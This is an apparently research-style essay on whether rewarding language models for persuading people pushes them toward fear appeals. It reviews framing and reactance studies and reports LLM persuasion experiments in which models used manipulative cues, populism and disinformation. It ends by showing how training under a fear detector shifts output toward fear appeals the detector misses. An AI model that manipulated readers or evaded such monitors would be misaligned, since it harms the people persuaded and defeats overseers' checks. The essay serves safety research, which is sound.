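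Research on framing compares messages that make almost the same argument, and finds tiny differences. In O'Keefe and Jensen's review of messages about detecting disease, loss frames had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of 0.04, or a d of about 0.08. In a screening letter, an effect of that size would raise a booking rate of 20% to 22.4%. For messages about preventing disease, their earlier review of 93 studies with 21,656 people found that gain frames were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.03, which would raise a 20% rate by less than two percentage points. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* mentions a review of this size among the evidence that supporters of gain frames use to argue that these frames are "much more effective".

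Training would magnify these differences. With β at 0.01, an advantage of 2.4 points would raise the share of loss frames from 10% to about 55% in screening letters, and a disadvantage of 1.8 points would lower it from 10% to about 2% in prevention letters. Neither change would necessarily count as drift toward fear appeals, because a loss frame need not frighten anyone. But if the difference in effect between a fear appeal and a good alternative is as small as the difference between the two frames, decades of experiments are too imprecise to predict which would work better for a particular topic.

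The framing studies also give little reason to think readers would object to one frame more than the other. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a meta-analysis of what makes people resist messages, found that gain and loss frames produced about the same reactance across 12 studies. That result concerns wording about losses and may not hold for graphic threats.

Albarracín defends the effectiveness of fear appeals, but in the University of Illinois press release she recommended against relying on fear alone and said that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts. Such training has usually required classes or counsellors, which a public health campaign may not be able to afford. A language model that can guide a reader through booking an appointment makes this kind of training much cheaper.

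## When threats provoke resistance, and whether the reward registers it

The average effect of a fear appeal includes its effect on readers who resist it. One person who gets a frightening letter from a clinic might resent being told what to do and put off a screening they would otherwise have booked. Another might book, but be so upset that they throw away the clinic's later letters unopened. A reward based on bookings would be lower because of the first person's delay, but it would not register the second person's unopened letters.

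### From a threatened freedom to resistance

The best-known account of why people resist pressure is the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter, Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they are often motivated to restore these freedoms when something threatens them. Researchers now usually divide the process into four steps. For a pushy screening letter, it might go like this:

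1. A reader believes that it is up to them whether to be screened.
2. The letter says that they must book this week, which threatens that freedom.
3. The reader gets angry and starts arguing with the letter in their head. This is reactance, and the theory predicts that it will be stronger the more the freedom matters to the reader.
4. The reader tries to restore the freedom, most directly by refusing to book.

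A fear appeal warns of harm, which is different from threatening the reader's freedom. In a message about cancer, "You must book this week" threatens the reader's freedom without mentioning the disease, while "found late it often kills" describes a harm without giving an order.

People can also restore a freedom indirectly. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, lists several ways, including criticizing the sender, denying the danger and exercising a related freedom. A student who resents a warning about binge drinking might smoke instead. A reward based on a single act, such as booking a screening, would not capture this kind of resistance, because someone could book the screening and then ignore the clinic's next letter, which is about flu vaccination.

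### Measuring anger and counter-arguing

Brehm believed that researchers could not measure reactance directly, so for decades they inferred it from its supposed effects. Reynolds-Tylus notes that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a message failed.

In 2005, the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on alcohol, that varied how strongly a message threatened people's freedom. Participants rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, and wrote down the thoughts they had while reading it. Assistants then counted the negative thoughts, excluding feelings and irrelevant thoughts.

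Dillard and Shen used these data to compare four descriptions of reactance: anger alone, counter-arguing alone, both with separate effects, and both as parts of a single state. The single-state description fitted best on both topics, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, also supported it.

Researchers also ask whether people felt the message threatened their freedom, since something else, such as bad grammar, might have annoyed them. The usual questionnaire, which *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* reproduces, includes the statements "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to manipulate me".

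### What a command costs

Rains's meta-analysis found that language such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny" makes people feel less free and increases reactance. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. According to Petrova's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (2026), Ma and colleagues looked for commands, absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. Milder messages used words like "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features did not predict how threatened people felt, so a letter with one "must" might feel as threatening as a letter full of them.

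The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* found that forceful language correlated with anger (0.21), negative thoughts (0.17) and reactance overall (0.20). Anger and negative thoughts, in turn, correlated negatively with persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a command would reduce the clinic's bookings. If forceful language affects bookings only through reactance, its correlation with booking is about 0.20 × −0.20, or −0.04, which is a d of about −0.08. An effect of that size would lower a booking rate of 20% to 17.8%, by the conversion used earlier for fear appeals. With β at 0.01, the selection formula would then divide the odds of a commanding letter by about 9, so a model that started with commands in half of its letters would end up with them in about 10%.

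The true effect of reactance on persuasion could be smaller than the observed link, because people were not randomly assigned to feel reactance. People who already dislike the advice probably get angrier and are also less likely to follow it. Reactance can also weaken a message without reversing its effect. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found no meta-analytic evidence that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change backfire, even though they may provoke reactance.

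Reminding readers that they have a choice can reduce reactance, but not reliably. Reynolds-Tylus describes an experiment in which students felt less pressured by a message about exercise when it ended with a short passage that included "You are free to decide for yourself". In a study of recycling, a similar ending helped only when the rest of the message was forceful. A third study, of radio advertisements for organ donation, found no benefit, possibly because its reminder was under ten words long, compared with more than 50 in the earlier work. Offering real options has worked more reliably. Students felt less pressured when a message about skin cancer recommended either sunscreen or protective clothing than when it recommended only one. The clinic could similarly offer a choice of dates.

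### Readers who look away

In defensive avoidance, a frightened reader stops paying attention to the letter, unlike an angry reader, who is still thinking about it. *Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* (2018), a study of indoor tanning, counts a conscious effort not to think about the subject as a defensive reaction.

The two reactions call for different remedies. Telling readers that the choice is theirs may calm someone who is angry, but it won't help someone too frightened to read on, who needs a reason to believe that screening works. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that defensive responses were greatest when a strong fear appeal came with a weak efficacy message. Other readers may resist because they suspect the clinic of exaggerating. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a separate motive from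 a threat to freedom. Evidence for the stated risk would probably address that concern better than a reminder about choice.

Avoidance is also harder to detect. A person who stops reading may feel no anger and have no objections to write down, so they would score low on a reactance questionnaire.

### Photographs of sick children

One of the best-known cases of a frightening message backfiring comes from an experiment on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues showed 1,759 American parents either one of four messages in favour of the vaccine or, as a control, a text about feeding birds. They published the results in 2014 as *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*. The percentages in the table are their estimates for parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines.

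| Message | Main effect compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Photographs of children with the diseases | 12.6% strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism, up from 8.9% |
| A mother's account of her baby in hospital with measles | 13.8% thought serious side effects very likely, up from 7.7% |
| A description of the diseases and their dangers | No significant effect |
| Evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism | 5.1% strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism, but the share very likely to vaccinate a future child fell from 70% to 45% |

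The photographs and the mother's story backfired on parents' beliefs but did not significantly change their intentions to vaccinate. Only the calm correction lowered those intentions. A model rewarded for stated intentions would therefore have learned to avoid the correction but not the photographs.

The result for the photographs is also fragile. The photographs multiplied the odds of greater belief in the autism link by 1.47, but the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 2.13, and this was one of 12 comparisons between a message and the control. The result for the mother's story is firmer, with an odds ratio of 1.92 and an interval from 1.33 to 2.77.

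Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, studied 120 students in Scotland and Italy, some of whom saw photographs of sick children with a warning that these were consequences "you may face". Immediately afterwards, those students rated serious vaccine side effects as more likely than the control group did, by 0.67 points on a six-point scale. A week later the gap was 2.17 points, and they had also become more hesitant about vaccinating a future child. If the effect was real, a reward collected on the first day would have missed most of it.

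The effect in the students probably wasn't real, at least at that size. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated the experiment in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* with the same materials and 380 British adults, using several questions for each belief instead of one. The photographs did not increase misconceptions or hesitancy, either immediately or a week later. They also did not backfire among the third of participants with the most negative attitudes to vaccines. The study could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as in the students.

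Live Science's *Measles Vaccine* and *Mistrust of the medical profession and higher disgust sensitivity* describe an experiment with 315 adults in which photographs of sick children, together with a mother's account, improved attitudes to vaccination rather than backfiring. A developer should therefore not count on backfire to keep frightening pictures out of a model's output.

Even where the photographs seemed to backfire, reactance may not have been the reason. Nyhan, Pluviano and their colleagues did not measure anger or counter-arguing. Ecker and colleagues suggest that people alarmed by the photographs may have mistaken their alarm for concern about the vaccine.

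### When readers know that an AI wrote it

People might resist an AI less than they resist a person. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that an AI can seem neutral because it has no personal opinion, as long as people don't think it is trying to win. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* suggests that people may worry less about losing face when a computer corrects them. The neutrality argument applies poorly to a model trained for persuasion, because its training rewards winning. Saving face also gave AI no advantage in an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. Talking with a language model about COVID-19 conspiracy theories reduced belief in them, but more so when participants thought they were talking to a human.

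*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) tested whether an AI label changes how smokers respond to fear appeals. ChatGPT wrote sombre and humorous messages about lesser-known effects of smoking, such as blindness and hip fractures. 480 American smokers read either one of these messages or a text about how tobacco grows. Each anti-smoking message had a label crediting it either to AI or to experts and creative writers. Smokers rated the AI source as less credible (5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.85), but the label made no significant difference to how much they argued with the message, how frightened they were or how far they felt it threatened their freedom.

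Pictures may provoke more resistance. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026), Bünzli and Eppler report three experiments with 2,580 Americans in total. In the third, everyone read a call for climate action. Some also saw a realistic AI-generated picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, with or without a label saying AI had made it.

| What participants saw or believed | Increase in feeling their freedom threatened | Willingness to make sacrifices (1 to 7) |
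|---|---|---|
| Text only | (comparison group) | 4.8 |
| Picture they took for a photograph | 0.33 | 4.9 |
| Picture they suspected was AI-generated | 0.68 | 4.3 |
| Picture labelled as AI-generated | 0.60 | 4.6 |

The picture raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about the same amount whatever people believed about its origin. Suspicion and labels therefore seem to have added resistance without reducing the distress. They also lowered trust in the sender.

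The researchers did not randomly assign people's beliefs about the picture, so those who suspected AI may have been less willing to make sacrifices anyway. But that can't explain the whole difference. Only 148 people took the unlabelled picture for a photograph, so if the three randomly assigned groups were about the same size, everyone who saw that picture averaged roughly 4.5, below the 4.8 for text alone. The fall for the labelled picture was not statistically significant.

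These results matter for training because readers may learn more about a message's origin after the developer has collected the reward. If the readers who supplied the reward thought a doctor had written the clinic's letters, the reward would leave out any resistance that an AI label might cause.

### Costs that arrive after the reward

Resistance, like distress, lowers the reward only when it makes readers less likely to do what the reward measures. If the reward is calculated separately for each message, it doesn't reflect whether readers unsubscribe, trust the sender less or avoid later messages.

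Suppose an organization can send either a frightening or a plain message each time it wants its readers to act. The frightening one gets 24% compliance but loses 5% of the remaining readers each time, while the plain one gets 20% and loses 1%. If c is the compliance rate and q is the share of readers lost, the chance that someone is still reading when message k arrives is (1 − q)^(k−1). Adding up the expected acts over n messages gives:

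acts per original reader = c × (1 − (1 − q)^n) / q

| Messages sent | Acts per reader, frightening | Acts per reader, plain | Readers left, frightening | Readers left, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 36% | 82% |

Frightening messages do better than plain ones on the first message, but the two are about equal after ten. After twenty, the frightening messages have produced 15% fewer acts and lost nearly two thirds of the readers. But when each message is scored separately, the frightening ones always look better by four percentage points. With β at 0.01, that advantage would raise their share of the model's output from 10% to about 86%.

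These rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If the frightening messages lost 3% of readers each time instead of 5%, the two kinds would be about level after twenty messages. The number of messages also matters. Frightening messages would take more than a decade to fall behind at a clinic that sends one screening letter a year, but under three months at a charity that emails its supporters every week.

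The example also assumes that the readers who leave are as likely to comply as those who stay. People who resent a message are probably less likely to comply, so losing them may reduce compliance less than the table shows. In the extreme case, the same 24 people out of 100 would comply every time, and only the others would leave. Fear appeals would then stay ahead however many messages the organization sent. After ten messages, only 60 people would be left, so the compliance rate would have risen from 24% to 40%. A developer might conclude that the model was getting better at persuasion, even though the number of people complying had not changed.

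Readers may also become resistant to advice from other organizations. Petrova reports that repeated exposure to bossy health messages could make people resist health advice in general. If the clinic's letters made readers less willing to listen to their pharmacist, counting the clinic's bookings would not reveal it.

An average can also hide resistance among a campaign's main audience. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes research on a New Zealand advertising campaign against drink-driving. Fatal crash rates fell among women aged 15 to 34 and men aged 35 to 54, but not among young men, the main target. The researchers did not show that reactance was the reason, though Ma and colleagues' results are tentative evidence that it reduces persuasion more among men. A model rewarded for the average response could keep using threats that the highest-risk group ignores.

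### Frightening without commanding

A model could learn to stop giving the reader commands but still appeal to fear. The clinic's letter might become: "Margaret was 54, about your age, when she put off her screening. By the time she felt ill, the cancer had spread. You may prefer to wait, and the decision is yours. Appointments are open on weekdays."

There is some evidence that such messages would do well. Reynolds-Tylus describes two experiments by Xu on advertisements against smoking and drunk driving. Viewers judged vivid, dramatic advertisements most effective when the language was not controlling, and got angriest when vivid advertisements used controlling language. Stories can help too, because they make the attempt to persuade less obvious. *Facts Tell, Stories Sell?* cites a meta-analysis in which stories provoked less resistance than other kinds of message.

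In Chang and colleagues' experiment, smokers argued less with the frightening messages than with the humorous ones, and felt about equally pressured by both. Unwelcome advice may therefore provoke as much resistance when funny as when frightening. The messages about blindness and hip fractures were news to many readers, which may have made them harder to argue with. But they did not significantly increase intentions to quit, so avoiding resistance was not enough to make the fear appeals effective.

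Subtracting measured reactance from the reward might not discourage such messages. The usual questionnaire asks whether readers felt that a message tried to manipulate or pressure them. Readers might report less of either from Margaret's story than from a blunt "you must book this week", even if the clinic had invented Margaret.

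## What language models have written when trained or told to persuade

People wrote most of the frightening messages discussed so far, from lectures on dental hygiene to fundraising emails. A language model may have different tendencies, which matter because training starts from them.

### Before any training

In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral for arguments that would change someone's mind on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. One prompt left the method open, and others asked for emotional or rational arguments. A program then calculated the percentage of words expressing anxiety, anger and other emotions.

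When the prompt left the method open, ten of the 12 models used their fewest anxiety words and eight used their most anger words. Even when asked for emotional arguments, the models used few anxiety words. The highest average was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 0.46% of words, or about one in 220.

If a model tends to express anger rather than anxiety, training would have less fear to amplify. But word counts can miss threats, as they could in Upworthy's headlines. The models are also old. The prompts for emotional and rational arguments described the reader's gender and personality, while the open prompt did not, which could explain some of the differences.

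### Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues studied a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in conversations with real people. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

The 3,603 people in the policy studies first rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. A control group then read six cards that argued for one side. Everyone else discussed the proposal for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again, and the researchers invited them to sign a petition and to give some of their bonus to a campaign group. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups did not exist.

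In about half of the conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. In the rest, it had only the goal of winning the person over, along with an instruction not to deceive anyone. A second language model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues:

- fear
- guilt
- false urgency
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- othering, which means blaming or disparaging an outside group
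- doubt about the people and institutions around the reader
- doubt about the reader's own perception

The model told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues in both cases. So a model with a persuasive goal sometimes uses fear even when nobody has asked it to.

The 8.8% covers all eight cues, so fear alone was rarer. But a passage counted as fear only if it exaggerated a real danger or invented one, so Gemini may have written more fear appeals than these figures show. For example, the clinic's true statement that bowel cancer often kills when found late would not count.

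Exaggeration is also hard to judge. The second model classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a harder set. When experts labelled a few of the harder replies, they matched ordinary raters no more often than chance. Detecting a drift of a few percentage points would require a more reliable count, perhaps by first checking only whether the text describes a harm to the reader.

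### Did the frightening conversations work?

Participants whose conversations contained fear or guilt cues were less likely to change their beliefs or to act as the model wanted. Belief change was greater in conversations that contained othering or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. The DeepMind team corrected these results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data for the first version.

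If fear caused the difference, training on compliance would push Gemini away from fear. But Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual cues to conversations or correct for the number of comparisons they made. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 comparisons, and one or two of those would probably pass the usual significance test by chance.

A bigger problem is that a model may turn to fear when someone is already resisting. Suppose it talks to 1,000 people who are open to a petition and 1,000 who are not, and that fear makes both groups slightly more likely to sign:

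| Participants | Conversations with fear | Signed without fear | Signed with fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 open to the petition | 10% | 50% | 52% |
| 1,000 resistant to it | 50% | 20% | 22% |

Fear raises signing by two points in each group, but the model used it mostly on people who were unlikely to sign. As a result, only 27% of all the people who got a frightening conversation sign, compared with 39% of the others, which makes fear appear to lower signing by 12 points.

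The instructions provide a better test, because the researchers assigned them at random. This table gives the share of people in the policy studies who did what the model or the cards were arguing for:

| What participants got | Signed the petition | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to manipulate | 40.3% | 14.7% |
| Model given only a goal | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| Cards | 33.6% | 12.1% |

Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues, but signing rates differed by only 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. That estimate is too imprecise to predict drift. At β = 0.01, a true difference of 1.5 points would multiply or divide the odds of manipulative messages by 4.5, depending on its direction. The comparison also changed all the cues together, so fear could have lowered signing while othering raised it.

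The health studies are closer to the clinic's situation. Participants chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. Among people who initially preferred the supplement the model argued against, 55% switched when the model had instructions to manipulate and 41% when it had only a goal. But the two groups were about equally likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement (11.0% and 9.9%). A reward for stated preferences might therefore have favoured manipulation much more strongly than a reward for compliance. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had tested the judging model, so it is unclear whether fear contributed to the switching.

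### Training on simulated shoppers and voters

Unlike the DeepMind team, which changed a model's instructions, El and Zou (2025) used fine-tuning in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 8 billion parameters, to sell electronics, win votes for congressional candidates and get attention for news stories on social media.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message that most readers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

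The table shows the results for text feedback. The second column gives how often simulated readers chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

| Task and model | Trained model chosen | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
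| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Both models also encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often on social media. These problems emerged even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

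El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make some of these changes sound larger than they are. Llama's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with increases in populism and disinformation that came from Qwen. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is the strongest single result, but Llama's fell on the same task.

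Some of the side effects of training depended on how the simulated readers were described. When the researchers described them by age, income and education instead of life story, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Fear is not among the problems measured, but the published examples contain some threat language. Before training, one candidate's statement called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it warned of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The later wording describes a harm to the country, not specifically to the reader, so it is a fear appeal only in the loose sense that applied to Obama's email about being outspent. It is a clearer case of othering, one of the two cues that were associated with more belief change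 in the DeepMind study.

The other examples don't suggest a move toward fear. The death toll given in a post about a bombing in Pakistan rose from 78 to 80 after training, but the post described harm to other people. A pitch for a watch case began "Protect your Garmin" before training and "Upgrade your Garmin" afterwards, so training removed the pitch's only hint of danger.

This kind of training could not have produced a large drift in any case. Suppose a share p of drafts contains fear, and a frightening draft beats a non-frightening one with probability w. The winner contains fear if both drafts do, or if only one does and it wins:

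share of winners with fear = p² + 2p(1 − p)w

If 10% of drafts are frightening, at most 19% of the winning drafts will be, even if readers choose the frightening draft over a calmer one every time. If they choose it 55% of the time, the share is 10.9%. Under the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's statements that were populist rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. If the trained model matched the winners' share exactly, the same formula implies that populist statements beat the others about 58% of the time, which is a modest preference. Repeating the process many times, or using reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, could turn that preference into a much larger shift.

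Cheng and You used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader to train a small Llama model. Over three rounds of argument, training raised the model's average effect on the reader from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. They also classified the strategies used by the models they studied, and the most common were evidence, credibility and impact.

Their transcripts also contain a possible threat. In one, the model argues against banning smartphones and social media for children under 16. The untrained model mostly repeated that phones give children educational resources and social connections. One trained version warned that a ban could drive phone use underground, leading to "increased risk-taking and exposure to mature content", which might alarm a parent. Another version, trained with a different algorithm, cited academic studies instead. Two transcripts can't establish a pattern,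 but they illustrate how the same reward can lead a model to warn of harm or to cite research.

### Training on what real people did

Meta's AdLlama was trained using data from people who didn't know they were helping to train a model. Jiang and colleagues built its reward model from about 7 million pairs of human-written ads, each of which Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times.

Even with a large amount of data, the reward model picked the ad with the higher click rate in only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That was enough to raise advertisers' click rates from about 3.1% to 3.3%. But the error in such a reward model can easily be larger than the real difference between two kinds of ad.

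The researchers saw some of these errors during training. The language model tended to write ads that were too long, so they added a penalty for length. After a certain number of steps, the predicted reward kept rising but the ads became repetitive or included irrelevant passages. The researchers therefore used human raters and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from earlier in training. Staff can easily spot a repetitive ad, but if the reward model overrated threats, the language model would write fluent, alarming ads, and nobody might notice the error.

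The way Meta calculated the reward also affects how much a small advantage matters. In the earlier example based on Upworthy's headlines, each click earned a reward of 1, so a difference of one click per 10,000 views had almost no effect. AdLlama's reward model instead learned which of two ads would get more clicks. In this method, the difference in reward between two kinds of ad is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

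difference in reward = log(w / (1 − w))

If frightening ads won 55% of comparisons, the difference would be log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, the selection formula would multiply their odds by about 7.4 and raise their share from 10% to 45%. The formula does not include how many extra clicks the frightening ads got, so a tiny advantage in clicks could cause a large drift if it were consistent enough to decide most comparisons.

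It is still unclear whether AdLlama's ads became more frightening, because Jiang and colleagues report how the ads performed but not what kinds of appeal they made. Most of the advertisers were businesses such as shops, restaurants and travel companies, which have little use for fear. They also had to approve each ad before Facebook showed it, and a restaurant owner would probably reject an ad about food poisoning, however many clicks the model predicted. Researchers should therefore count fear cues in everything the model suggests, not just in the ads that run.

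A study from October 2026 tested how much each stage of training adds to persuasion. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a small Llama model that still refused some requests to be persuasive. They trained it in three stages:

1. It imitated text from conspiracy websites, which stopped the refusals.
2. It imitated arguments from a dataset on persuasion.
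3. It learned to prefer the arguments in that dataset that had moved real readers most.

Of the 835 participants, some read texts from one of these versions, tailored to them, on ten American political questions. Others read texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts.

| Source of the text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| After stage 1 | 0.103 |
| After stage 2 | 0.178 |
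| After stage 3 | 0.185 |

Imitating persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Learning which arguments had worked best added only 0.03, which was not significant, although the study could have missed a gain of up to about 0.2. Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that there may have been little left to learn in the third stage, because it used the same dataset as the second.

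Only the third stage resembles a persuasion reward, so this result is a reason to doubt that a short run of training with such a reward would change a model much. The result also suggests that a model could write more fear appeals by imitating alarming text, before anyone rewards it for persuasion. Conspiracy websites are a plausible source of such text, but the study measured attitudes, not fear cues.

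### Why a simulated audience can mislead

Developers use simulated audiences because real readers are slow and expensive. But models may write differently for a simulated audience. When Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk with language models playing participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance, its replies contained manipulative cues more than twice as often as they did with human participants.

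| Instructions to the model | Replies with cues, real people | Replies with cues, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The team thinks the simulated participants probably behaved differently from real people. The prompts may also have been harsher, since the researchers could push the model further when no real person would read the result. Either way, training that begins with simulated conversations may produce more manipulative replies that could be reinforced than training that begins with real ones.

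Simulated readers may also respond differently than people do. In one of Cheng and You's transcripts, the simulated reader starts out neutral about whether ice melts when heated, and asks for more details. Some simulated readers are much easier to persuade than others. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a reader based on Llama by 0.23 points out of seven, and one based on Mistral by 1.48. A persuader's reward can therefore depend heavily on which model the developer chose as the audience.

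For fear appeals, the most serious limitation of simulated readers is that they may not get angry or leave. El and Zou's readers always had to choose one of two messages, whereas a real patient can throw both away. A frightening letter that annoyed all 20 readers could therefore still win if the other letter was dull.

Real readers can also check claims against what they already know. El and Zou note that people might penalize invented claims, which could reduce the harmful side effects they found. For example, someone whose doctor has explained their risk of bowel cancer might notice if the clinic's letter stated double that risk, while a simulated patient with a one-paragraph life story would have no earlier explanation to compare it with.

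These differences could make simulated audiences either too favourable to fear appeals or not favourable enough. A language model can't get bowel cancer, so its response to a threat depends on what it has learned from text about how people respond. It might exaggerate how readily frightened people act, or it might compare the arguments and ignore the threat. Either error could reverse the direction of drift if the true difference between frightening and other messages is only a few points.

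There is some evidence that simulated readers can predict people's preferences. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated readers. But they only stated a preference and did not buy anything, and a description of a product such as a watch case gives little opportunity for fear appeals. The same test with cancer screening letters would be more informative.

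### The missing experiment

None of these studies both trained a model on whether people complied and counted fear cues in its messages. The DeepMind study measured both compliance and fear but did not train the model. Meta trained a model on real behaviour, but only clicks, and did not report fear cues.

An experiment that did both could use real requests with small stakes, such as signing a petition or turning on a security setting. Half of the topics should concern a risk to the reader, because the petitions and charities in earlier studies were mostly about other people. The model would write a different message for each reader and receive a reward of 1 if the reader took the requested action and 0 otherwise.

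With 50,000 readers and fear in 10% of messages, about 5,000 people would get a frightening one. If the compliance rate were around 20%, the researchers could estimate the difference in compliance between frightening and other messages to within about 1.2 percentage points. They could then use the selection formula to predict the drift before any training. If the model drifted as predicted, that would be good evidence that the reward was responsible.

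Two comparison models would help to rule out other explanations. One would get the same training but with the rewards shuffled at random among the messages, so any drift it showed would come from the training process and not from readers' behaviour. The other would train on a simulated audience's responses to the same messages, to show whether simulated readers push a model in the same direction as real ones.

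Counting the fear cues would be relatively easy. Raters who don't know which model wrote each message would need to read about 700 messages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share containing fear cues. They should also rate messages from versions saved at several points during training, in case fear appeals increase early and later decline.

The researchers would have to repeat the training several times with different readers. In a single run, a few unusually persuasive frightening messages early in training could start a drift that would not happen in other runs. Five runs that all drifted the same way would be more convincing than one run with five times as many readers.

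Ethics would limit the experiment, because some messages might frighten people with false claims. Checking each message before sending it would prevent most of that harm, but also stop the model from learning whether false threats work. The result would apply to models that can use only true threats, which is the more useful case for a clinic.

Meta could answer part of the question without new training. It had both AdLlama and the model it started from, so it could have both rewrite the same advertisements and ask raters to count the fear cues. El and Zou have released their simulation environments, so other researchers could run the same comparison on campaign statements, where threats are easier to write than in advertisements for shops.

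## Designing a reward that does not pay for fear

Developers can change a persuasion reward without first finding out whether it favours fear. They can penalise frightening messages, require such messages to meet certain conditions, or base the reward on a better measure than people's first response. After training, they can also check how the model has changed. The support for these options comes mostly from arithmetic and research done for other purposes, rather than from trials of the reward.

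### Penalizing detected fear

The most direct option is to lower the reward whenever a detector, usually a second language model, marks a message as a fear appeal. This is easy to do because the detector can check every message before anyone receives it. But detectors miss some fear appeals, and training can make those misses much more common.

Suppose again that 10% of the clinic's letters use fear before training, and that they get 22% compliance compared with 20% for the rest. The detector catches 80% of the fear appeals, and each one it catches costs 0.05. With β at 0.01, the selection formula treats the letters as follows:

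- Fear appeals that the detector catches start at 8% of letters. Their reward is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17, three points below ordinary letters, so training multiplies their weight by e⁻³, or 0.05, relative to ordinary letters.
- Fear appeals that the detector misses start at 2%. They keep their two-point advantage, so training multiplies their weight by e², or 7.4.
- Ordinary letters start at 90%, and their weight stays the same.

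The new weights are 0.004, 0.148 and 0.900. Dividing each by their sum, 1.052, gives the shares in the last column.

| Share of all letters | Before training | After training, no penalty | After training, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear the detector catches | 8% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Fear the detector misses | 2% | 9% | 14% |
| All fear | 10% | 45% | 14% |

The penalty helps, since 14% is much less than 45%. But fear is still more common than before training, although judging by the clinic's own figures, it has almost disappeared. The detector now flags 0.4% of letters, down from 8%. The detector hasn't changed, but it now catches fewer than 3% of the fear appeals, down from 80%, because training has replaced the threats it can detect with others that it misses.

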